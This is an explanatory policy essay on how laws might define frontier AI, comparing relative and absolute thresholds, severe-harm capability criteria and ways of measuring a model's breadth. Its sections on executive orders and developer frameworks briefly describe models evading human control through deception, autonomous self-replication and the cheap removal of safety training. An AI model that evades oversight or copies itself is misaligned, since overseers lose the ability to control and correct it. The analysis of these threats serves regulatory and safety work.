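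How much this matters depends on what the law requires. If the law requires testing before release, that testing is finished by the time the model leaves the category. Leaving the category also matters less for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot recall the copies or repair their safeguards anyway. The developer of a closed model keeps that control, so a duty to monitor misuse could remain useful for years, and a relative definition would end it too early.

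The open-weight model that can do roughly what the best model could do thirteen months earlier is more worrying. Back then, people could perhaps reach the ability only through a company's website, where the company could refuse requests and close accounts. Now anyone with suitable hardware can use it and remove whatever safeguards came with it. Under the relative definition, the ability counts as out of date just when control over it is weakest. Brundage and colleagues' proposal does not resolve this problem because it largely sets open-weight models aside, as its audits deal mainly with information and safeguards that closed developers keep private.

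An absolute definition fixes a level of ability, so a model's classification does not depend on what its competitors achieve. The EU's general-purpose category works this way, since a model that performs a wide range of tasks today will still do so in ten years. The drawback is that the category keeps growing, until it includes many models that regulators understand well and that nobody needs to examine closely. Better defences can also make the fixed level out of date, as they can with a fixed compute threshold. For example, an ability to find software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to repair those flaws.

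The choice between a relative and a fixed line should therefore probably depend on the purpose of the duty. A relative line suits research and early testing, which aim to learn about new abilities. For safeguards against a particular danger, a fixed line is more suitable, because the danger does not shrink when a better model comes out. The AI Act contains both kinds, since its definition of the capabilities behind systemic risk adds a comparison with the most advanced models.

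### Broad but harmless, narrow but dangerous

Supporters of a breadth criterion argue that a regulator can judge an exam scorer from its purpose but cannot do the same for a model with thousands of possible uses, so someone has to examine what the model can do. They can accept the obvious objection that broad ability is not necessarily dangerous, since a small chatbot can translate a menu, summarise a football match and explain a tax form without threatening anybody. Their argument justifies documentation and perhaps some testing. It would not justify a ban or expensive security measures for every broad model unless evidence showed that general ability reliably indicates dangerous ability.

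The competence requirement weakens the objection somewhat, because a model that does many tasks badly falls outside Article 3(63). But Lenhart and colleagues question whether only competent models should be regulated, since incompetence is often the reason for regulating people. A model that gives bad but convincing medical advice could hurt many patients, though this harm has little to do with frontier capability.

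The objection that a narrow model can be dangerous is harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues concede that a system trained on certain kinds of data might have dangerous abilities while scoring poorly on general benchmarks. Their definition excludes such a system, but they would still consider auditing it. They suggest that a rule could set one threshold for general ability and others for particular risks, and cover any system that meets at least one of them.

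The alternative, which Anderljung and colleagues preferred, is to leave narrow models to laws about their particular uses, but that works only where such laws exist. The EU's high-risk list is strongest on products and on decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. A research tool for designing proteins or viruses does not obviously belong on it. Sector rules are therefore a good reason to exclude an exam scorer from a definition of frontier AI, but not a specialised biology model.

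## The case for defining frontier AI by severe-harm capabilities

A severe-harm criterion defines frontier AI by particular dangerous abilities, chiefly in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control. Its supporters argue that frontier AI laws exist to prevent catastrophes, so they should cover models with abilities that could cause one. A specialised biology model that could help someone start a pandemic would therefore count as frontier AI, even if it could do little else.

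### Following the danger directly

The Center for Data Innovation points out that the statutes define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. A model contributes to such an event through specific abilities, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a nerve agent or to break into a power company's network. A regulator who tests for those abilities does not have to assume that more computation means more ability, or that more general ability means more danger.

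The Center for Data Innovation made this case in August 2026, objecting that compute rules can impose different duties on two models with identical capabilities because one took less computation to make. A draft bill in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would still write the 10^26 FLOP threshold into federal law. The Center wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that assesses AI models, define frontier AI instead. After consulting companies, CAISI would write a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities relevant to the risks in question and set out a process for updating it. The proposal doesn't specify which capabilities would count or how CAISI would measure them.

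Better algorithms do not weaken a definition based on severe-harm capabilities. If a developer learns to train an equally dangerous model with a hundredth of the compute, the definition still covers the new model.

Knowing which dangerous ability a model has also helps a regulator choose a remedy. A regulator cannot tell from a compute figure what could go wrong. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, it makes sense to give the software's makers early access so they can fix the flaws before attackers find them. Early access would make little sense for a model that can help design a pathogen, because nobody can protect people against a new pathogen as quickly as developers can patch software.

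In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum considers capability thresholds a workable compromise, since they are closer to harm than compute and easier to measure than risk. Defining frontier AI by risk itself would mean setting a limit on the likelihood and size of a harm, much as aviation regulators set acceptable rates of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Such risks are harder to measure for AI because it lacks aviation's long records and well-understood ways of failing. The Forum concedes that capability thresholds can miss how people will use a system after release.

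The Center for Data Innovation also wants the category to stay small, which may conflict with its proposal to define it by severe-harm capabilities. Any fixed capability threshold covers more companies as more of them reach it.

### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the best-known definition of this kind. It used the term "dual-use foundation model", and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes the wording in full. A model had to meet all of these conditions:

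- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally with self-supervision.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performed at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health, or "could be easily modified" to do so.

The order's first three conditions concern size and breadth, so it did not define frontier AI by danger alone. A biology model with two billion parameters would have been too small to meet the second condition, however dangerous its capabilities.

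The order gave three examples of dangerous tasks. The first was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The four verbs are alternatives, so a model that helped only with acquiring materials could qualify. The example covers only help to non-experts, so a model useful only to professional weapons scientists would not fit it, though it might still fall under the general wording about serious risks.

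The second example is enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets. It applies to experts as well as non-experts, since the concern is automation and even a skilled attacker can work on only a few targets at a time. Defenders also find flaws, but the example requires both finding and exploiting them.

The third example is permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". This requires no human attacker, because the model itself may evade control. Autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to new computers and keeps itself running, would often involve such evasion. But the order did not name replication, and a model that copied itself openly would not fit the example.

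The clause about easy modification matters because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and other people can undo that training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), which proposes matching access to a model's capability, cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Another group did something similar with only about a hundred training examples. The order therefore counted a model even if its developer had added safeguards against the dangerous uses. This seems right for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, since otherwise a developer could leave the category by adding a filter that users can remove. However, the order did not explain how easy a modification had to be, and removing a refusal is much easier than teaching a model virology it never learned.

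In practice, the order's reporting duties did not depend on any of this. The order told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for them and, in the meantime, applied a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold could cover the specialised biology models that the main definition excluded. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

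### The order of June 2026

US federal policy now uses one severe-harm capability to identify frontier models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq (2026), the change was a response to new models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves.

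The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not otherwise define the term. It sets no compute figure and does not require breadth, so a narrow hacking model could presumably qualify, but a general-purpose model with alarming biological abilities and ordinary cyber abilities would not.

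The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic intelligence for the Department of War, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. On a close reading, the phrase refers to setting the threshold. According to the summary on Mondaq, it means deciding which models meet the threshold, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the Director does both. That is probably right, since few people outside the NSA could apply a secret threshold.

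A designation leads to a request but imposes no legal duty. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day period. The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

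Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and officials reportedly approved a broad launch by 8 July.

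The Center for American Progress says this is effectively a licensing system. It has a point about the pressure on companies, but we can learn little about the capability threshold from these cases. Both happened before the administration had finished its framework, and export controls rest on a different legal authority. There is no public evidence that a benchmark score decided either case.

The administration completed the framework by its 1 August deadline, according to a White House official in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, Conner's *The Many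 Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know. The Center for American Progress applies the British government's 2023 definition of frontier AI to covered models, but nothing in the order supports that.

A later agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers more dangers. Six companies signed the one-page voluntary document on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that its internal controls address cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models gaining unintended access to technical systems. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).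 The Accord is a promise by particular companies, so it does not settle which models a law should cover.

### How developers write capability thresholds

AI companies have more practice than legislators at describing dangerous abilities. Most of their safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum defines as abilities that may pose unacceptable risk unless the developer adds safeguards. Three of the best known are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies revise these documents often, so it matters which version is being discussed.

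OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. One way it can reach Critical is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way it can reach Critical is by developing working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help.

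Anthropic's February 2026 policy divides chemical and biological danger in a similar way. CB-1 covers AI that significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds produce known kinds of weapons. CB-2 covers AI that helps produce novel weapons, which could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of these levels, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The level for cyberattacks also depends on added expected harm. These definitions are closer to measuring risk than OpenAI's, because expected harm depends on how many people would try to misuse the model as well as on what the model can do.

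| Framework | Less demanding biological threshold | More demanding biological threshold | Separate threshold for autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: known threats, people with basic training | Critical: new threats, experts; or a full production cycle without human help | No; a research topic |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | CB-1: known kinds of weapon, people with basic training | CB-2: novel weapons | No |
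| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | One level: added expected harm on a severe scale | None | No |

All three companies have treated autonomous replication as a danger, but none of these versions gives it a separate threshold. OpenAI lists replication among its research categories, which it studies without setting a High or Critical level. Anthropic had a replication threshold in its first policy but replaced it in October 2024, putting more weight on whether a model can do AI research by itself. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, included a level for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. Later versions dropped that level and instead considered whether a model could use reasoning to get around human oversight.

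Toh and Jain would give replication a larger role. They propose three tiers of access to AI, and want tests of dangerous capabilities, including autonomous replication, to count most in deciding which systems belong in the top tier. They also rate systems by autonomy from 0 to 4. A system at level 4 can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. A rating of 3 or 4 pushes a system towards the top tier even if its test scores would not. Because an agent's autonomy depends partly on the tools and permissions people give it, the same model could fall into different tiers under this rule.

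These company thresholds set duties for models that a developer has already decided to test. In OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Neither threshold determines which companies a law covers, and a developer without a framework has no such thresholds.

A legislature that copied the companies' wording into a definition would also adopt their choices about how much harm is tolerable. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The state laws set their threshold at a billion dollars. A model could therefore pose a risk of catastrophe under these laws while falling well short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

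### Dangers that nobody listed

Any list of dangerous abilities reflects what its drafters were worried about at the time. The June 2026 order covers cyberattacks because new cyber abilities had just alarmed the government. If the next unexpected danger is in biology, or in an area nobody has named, the order's threshold won't cover it. This is a particular problem for a definition of frontier AI, because one of the main reasons for having the category is that new models are unpredictable. A rule based on compute or breadth covers a strong new model before anyone knows which dangerous abilities it has.

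Drafters can make the list open-ended, as the 2023 order did by introducing its three examples with "such as". Under that wording, an unlisted ability could qualify if it posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. But somebody still has to notice the ability, and a developer cannot easily test for a danger that the law has not described.

*Legal Considerations* discusses another approach, regulating a model because it is unfamiliar. American chemicals law works roughly like this. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the country, and any substance not on it counts as new and needs a licence. An AI regulator might likewise treat a model as frontier AI until it understood what the model could do. But while a chemist can say whether two substances are the same, every new AI model differs from the last, so the regulator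 would need either some measure of how unfamiliar a model was or broad discretion to decide.

A third remedy is to keep the list short but change it quickly. De Mooy would combine any trigger with incident reports, checks for important changes after training, and the authority to update the criteria. Toh and Jain keep training compute as a floor, which gives some protection when capability tests miss something.

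A list of severe harms can deliberately leave some harms out. The Center for Data Innovation argues that frontier AI laws should leave discrimination, surveillance and misuse of personal data to other laws, which regulate how people use a system. That division is reasonable, but it does not address unforeseen catastrophes. A list of dangerous abilities therefore looks too risky as the only test for what counts as frontier AI, though it remains a good way to decide what a covered developer must do.

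### Tests that nobody can contest

The June order shows a different weakness, because a company cannot argue that it falls below a threshold it has never seen. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that the benchmark is secret because adversaries could use a published one to work out which attacks the government can detect. But the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Even a model's own developers may not learn the result if they lack security clearance. Semafor noted before the August briefing that companies left out of it would struggle to decide whether to take part.

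Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. Outsiders could not tell such a decision from an honest one.

De Mooy proposes that the government publish the criteria for designation and keep the tests secret. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government announced the key length at which encryption software came under control, so companies knew whether their software was covered, but it kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the kinds of cyber ability that lead to a designation and the standard of evidence, but not the test problems. De Mooy would add a written explanation of each decision, a right of appeal and automatic release when the review period ends.

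The comparison is helpful but makes AI testing look somewhat more straightforward than it is. Anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, but applying a published criterion such as "can attack well-defended networks without human help" requires a test. A company could know what the government was looking for and still be unsure of the result.

Independent assessment would help catch the NSA's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the agency both writes the standard and judges models by it, so nobody outside can check its work. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and work for the agencies concerned, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies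 would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time. Because the centres depend on government sponsors, they would also be less independent of the Department of War than of AI companies.

These problems are not unique to capability definitions. A government could also classify a compute threshold, and CAISI could publish a capability definition after open consultation, as the Center for Data Innovation wants. But the recent direction is discouraging. De Mooy writes that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assesses.

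### How much help counts

Almost any informative tool, including a chemistry textbook, helps a weapons maker a little. A severe-harm definition therefore needs a word such as "materially", "substantially" or "significantly", and critics can fairly ask what that word means.

Suppose 2 out of 100 untrained people can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 6 out of 100 can do it with a model. The model has tripled the success rate, but 94 people still fail. One regulator could call this a substantial reduction in the barrier, while another could consider four more successes per hundred people too few to qualify. The judgment also depends on the baseline. If free models already raise the figure to 5, the new one adds very little. But if regulators compare each new model only with existing ones, a series of small increases could take the figure from 2 to 50 without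 any single model counting as a substantial reduction.

The developers' wordings show how to make a capability threshold less vague. A usable threshold specifies who receives the help, what they are trying to do and what they could have done without the model. OpenAI compares models with the tools of 2021, so the baseline does not rise as models improve, and gradual gains still add up. A regulator could add a number, such as a doubling of the success rate in a controlled trial. Any such number would be partly arbitrary, as is the compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

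Someone also needs the authority to choose it. *Legal Considerations* suggests that a statute can describe capabilities in general terms while an agency writes the detailed criteria. The US Supreme Court made this harder in 2024, when *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended the rule that courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In 2010, for example, the Department of Energy interpreted "small electric motor", a phrase in an energy law, to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small, and the department won under the old rule. Today a court would decide for itself which reading was better.

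A judge could likewise have to choose between an agency's figure and a developer's in a dispute over "materially helps". Congress can largely avoid this by expressly telling an agency to define the term, as Biden's order did with the Department of Commerce. The Center for Data Innovation's proposal would do this if Congress enacted it. A state or federal statute that merely banned "material" help, and left an agency to infer its power to define the word, would be much easier to challenge.

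## Measuring breadth by counting tasks or profiling abilities

A law can use breadth to define frontier AI only if someone can measure it. Counting the tasks a model can do, as the EU AI Act's phrase "a wide range of distinct tasks" suggests, is difficult because tasks have no natural unit and nobody has a complete list of them. Some researchers therefore test a small set of general abilities, such as comprehension and reasoning, and treat a model as broad if it scores well enough across them. Burden and colleagues' framework for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre turns this idea into a procedure a regulator could follow.

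### Counting tasks

Suppose model A translates between any two of 20 languages and does nothing else. Model B translates from English into French, summarises documents, writes code, solves algebra problems and answers questions about tax. If translation is one task, A does one task and B does five. If each direction of each language pair is a separate task, A does 380 and B still does five. One could split B's other tasks too, by programming language or by type of tax, and there is no obvious place to stop.

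Burden and colleagues suggest in a footnote that this matters little, because a regulator who divides tasks more finely can adjust what counts as a "wide range". That works if finer division raises every model's count in proportion, but the finer count reverses the order of A and B, so any minimum low enough to include B would also include A.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards counting the functions a system offers to outside users, though they admit that this is not fully rigorous. A language model whose only function is to continue text would count as specialised, even if people could use it to translate, summarise and write code. They also consider weighting uses by the money they earn, but BlackRock's investment software Aladdin would then probably look more general than any chatbot.

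### Choosing which tasks to test

A regulator could test a sample of tasks instead of counting them all, but there is no register of tasks to sample from, as there is of voters for a pollster. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the world. Grover walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

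Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of tests in English. Many researchers took high scores on these as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. Raji and colleagues object that the teams that built such benchmarks mostly used whatever tasks were easily available, without a theory of which abilities the tasks should represent. A high score on such a collection is weak evidence of how well a system would do on other tasks.

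They conclude that no dataset can adequately measure general ability, but that standard is probably too strict for a law. Almost any varied set of tests would let a regulator separate chatbots from speech transcribers, even if the tests weren't a representative sample of all tasks. For models near the threshold, however, the choice of tests can decide the result.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, treat breadth as average performance across many tasks. They define a model's generality as

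generality of M = expected value of f(M, t), with t drawn from Q

Here f(M, t) is how well model M does task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution that weights the tasks. They argue against a permanent list of tasks. In their thought experiment, an engineer assumes that handball and badminton are the only sports worth mastering and builds a robot that fails at polo. A permanent list in a law could similarly encourage developers to train for the listed tasks.

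A changing list of tasks still needs weights. Suppose model C succeeds at 90% of coding tasks and 30% of writing tasks, while model D succeeds at 60% of both. With equal weights, they tie at 60%. C's average rises to 72% if coding gets 70% of the weight and falls to 48% if it gets 30%, while D's stays at 60%. Dhar and colleagues ask only for a diverse and representative sample, so the regulator must still decide what the sample should represent.

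### Capability and generality

An average also doesn't show which tasks a model fails. Dhar and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. To tell such models apart, they draw on *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021), which separates capability from generality, two things people usually combine under "general intelligence". Capability is the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, and generality is how consistently it succeeds at all tasks up to that difficulty.

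Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) note in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* that people consider a pocket calculator general at multiplication even though it fails on numbers with too many digits. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not seem general, because it would fail at easy problems too.

To measure this, an evaluator first gives each test question a difficulty, h. Let ψ(h) be the share of questions of difficulty h that the system answers correctly. Then, with the integrals running from zero difficulty upwards:

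capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality: Γ = 1/S

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. Spread is how far that curve departs from a step, where the system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. The three hypothetical systems below have the same capability but very different generality.

| Tasks the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
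|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| 80% up to difficulty 5, 20% from 5 to 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 50% at every difficulty up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

Dhar and colleagues cite this measure but define spread as dispersion around the average difficulty. Under their formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 is less general than one that solves everything up to 5, which is unlikely to be what they intended. The 2021 formula avoids this problem because it gives both systems zero spread.

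Measuring success by difficulty also avoids one version of the counting problem. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two agents that both average 62.5% on six tasks of four questions each. The first looks more general because it gets something right in every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. But when the same 24 questions are grouped by subject, the first agent fails every question in one subject. The second does well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones, so measured by difficulty it is the more general of the two, as the ordinary calculator is.

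Real systems can also be capable without being general. The same researchers compared 48 people with 12 computer programs at continuing sequences of letters. Two programs that looked for regular arithmetic steps scored very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard sequences with such steps but missed simple sequences of other kinds. Among 496 people who did a maze test, capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). They were closely correlated in an image-recognition test, though the test's design may have caused this.

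The EU's definition seems to require both generality and capability, since a model must display "significant generality" and perform its tasks "competently". Generality alone would not work as a criterion, because a system that could do every trivial task but nothing harder would have infinite generality.

The formula's result still depends on which questions the evaluator includes. If most of them are about translation, a good translator will look general. It also depends on how the evaluator measures difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs at classifying iris flowers, a decision tree was the most general under one measure of difficulty and a different kind of program was under another.

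### Rating what each question demands

The ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") method measures difficulty on a scale that works across very different tasks. It rates each question separately for each ability needed to answer it. Burden and colleagues used the 2025 preprint, and Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) have since published the method in *Nature* as *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*.

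ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension and logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A written rubric describes each level from 0 to 5 and above. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced nearly 290,000 ratings.

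The ratings are a good argument against measuring breadth by counting the benchmarks a model passes. Zhou and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks reliably measured only what its makers claimed. MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation but mostly tested whether a model could pick out the necessary information from the text.

To measure a model's logical reasoning, an evaluator starts with the questions at level 1 for logic and discards any that require more than level 1 of another ability, so that the model is less likely to fail for an unrelated reason. The evaluator then calculates the share of correct answers, repeats the process at each higher level and fits a falling curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve shows it succeeding half the time.

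One of the tested models is a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. It scores 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in learning and abstraction. The benchmarks GSM8K and OlymMATH Hard are both presented as tests of mathematical reasoning, but they require different levels of these abilities. A typical question in GSM8K, which covers school mathematics, requires only levels 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and the model answers 90.5% of the benchmark correctly. OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, requires levels of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model answers 13.3% correctly.

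If a model's abilities predict how well it will do at untested tasks, a regulator no longer needs a complete list of tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a program to predict, from a question's ratings alone, whether a model would answer it correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model they trained to make the same prediction from the question text did about as well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped much more than the program's on new benchmarks.

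Profiling abilities is the best available answer to the sampling problem, but it is only partial. The predictions get worse as the questions become less familiar, and even the new benchmarks contain only questions with answers that someone can mark. Work that takes an office a week may involve demands that are missing from all of these benchmarks.

### From abilities to a legal category

Burden and colleagues begin with 14 abilities that earlier researchers had listed for AI, drawing on a standard theory of human intelligence. The list includes planning, memory, communication, navigation and self-control. To spare developers from testing everything, they keep the four domains that they consider most relevant:

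- Attention and search, which means focusing on relevant information and finding items that fit a description.
- Comprehension and expression, which means understanding and producing language or other meaningful content.
- Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which means generalising from examples or instructions.
- Quantitative and logical reasoning.

An assessment would go as follows:

1. The evaluator decides what is being tested, including any tools the model may use.
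2. The evaluator excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, which presumably removes a chess program.
3. The remaining models take tests in each of the four domains. If a model works with both text and speech, only the better result counts.
4. The evaluator converts the scores to a human scale, on which one person in 10 can answer a question at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, and so on.
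5. The evaluator combines the four scores, either by averaging them or by counting how many reach a set level.

The last step can matter a great deal for an uneven model. Suppose a model scores 5, 5, 5 and 1, and the line is 4.0. It passes on the arithmetic mean, which is exactly 4.0. It fails on the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the scores), which is 3.3, and on the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more and is 2.5. It would pass a rule that required three of the four domains to reach the line, but fail one that required all four.

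### Where the line would fall

Burden and colleagues tried the framework on 15 models, using the ADeLe levels without converting them to a human scale. The table gives the arithmetic means for six of the models.

| Model | Average score | Line at 3.5 | Line at 4.0 | Line at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
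| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Models passing, out of all 15 | | 8 | 4 | 1 |

At a threshold of 4.0, the small distilled model passes, while a Llama model with about 29 times as many parameters fails. GPT-4o also fails, although Burden and colleagues name it as an example of a model that passes at this level. They give no margins of error for the averages, so it is hard to know whether a shortfall of 0.1 is meaningful. Which of the three kinds of average is used doesn't change which models pass at any of these thresholds, because most of the models have fairly even scores.

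Burden and colleagues do not recommend a threshold, but they describe 4.0 as fitting what regulators would expect of "competent" performance. That looks much too high for the EU's category of general-purpose models. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the compute level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, but the Act's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. A threshold of 4.0 would therefore exempt Llama from both the general-purpose and the systemic-risk duties.

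Recital 98's figure of one billion parameters suggests a far lower threshold, since Llama 3.2 1B is about that size and averages 1.61. A threshold of 1.6 would include 13 of the 15 models. Burden and colleagues assumed thresholds between 3 and 4 for their experiment, partly to limit how many models would qualify. Limiting the number is reasonable when defining frontier AI, but EU lawmakers meant the general-purpose category to be wider.

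A rule that counts the domains in which a model scores high enough, instead of averaging its scores, creates different borderline cases. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring three domains out of four, since even the best models have occasional blind spots. The distilled Qwen-14B is probably a borderline case. If its average of 4.13 includes the reasoning and abstraction scores that Zhou and colleagues report, its other scores must average slightly below 4.0. It would then fail a rule that required 4.0 in every domain, but it might pass one that required 4.0 in only three.

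The number of domains is unsettled. Burden and colleagues propose four, mention five when describing the experiment and show six in the chart of results. The chart separates verbal comprehension from verbal expression, and logical from quantitative reasoning. A model could therefore pass four of the six with only two of the original domains, language and reasoning. Profiling abilities reduces the counting problem, but someone still has to decide how to separate one ability from another.

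### Which abilities to include

The four domains leave out knowledge, and this omission probably helps the small distilled model. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on the knowledge scales depend mostly on a model's size, while training a model to reason step by step raises its reasoning scores even when it is small. Llama might overtake Qwen-14B if knowledge counted. The EU's definition is about the distinct tasks a model can do, and a model that knows medicine, law and chemistry can do more of them than one that doesn't. A regulator could still defend leaving knowledge out, since a model with a search tool can look facts up.

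Leaving out planning is harder to defend for frontier AI because developers increasingly build agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and a model's scores in the four domains may not show how well it does this.

The ADeLe Team argued in a 2026 post that the initial choice of abilities matters little, provided that evaluators then build predictive models and select the relevant ones. That may be true for predicting performance, but a legal test with four fixed domains and a fixed threshold has no such second step. Zhou and colleagues also tried smaller subsets of their scales, and none came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power. The evidence for ADeLe therefore supports the 18 scales much better than an average of four domains.

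The current version of ADeLe also tests only language. The EU's category can include image and video generators, and Burden and colleagues want each model tested on the kinds of input and output it was built for. Someone would first have to write and rate the tests for images and video.

One alternative is to have experts judge what level AI has reached in each ability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published scales of this kind in June 2025. The ADeLe Team accepts that this approach is simpler and useful for policymakers, but prefers levels that come from test results. That preference seems right for a legal definition, because an expert's judgment is harder to check than a test score, which a disputing developer can ask someone to verify by repeating the test.

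### Comparing models with people

Averaging scores across domains assumes that level 4 in attention is comparable with level 4 in reasoning. Zhou and colleagues designed their scales to allow such comparisons. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the same rating method to a different set of 18 capabilities. In that paper, level 4 means a high demand on the capability in question, and the levels of two capabilities need not be equivalent in absolute terms. If that is also true of the four domains, their average has no clear meaning.

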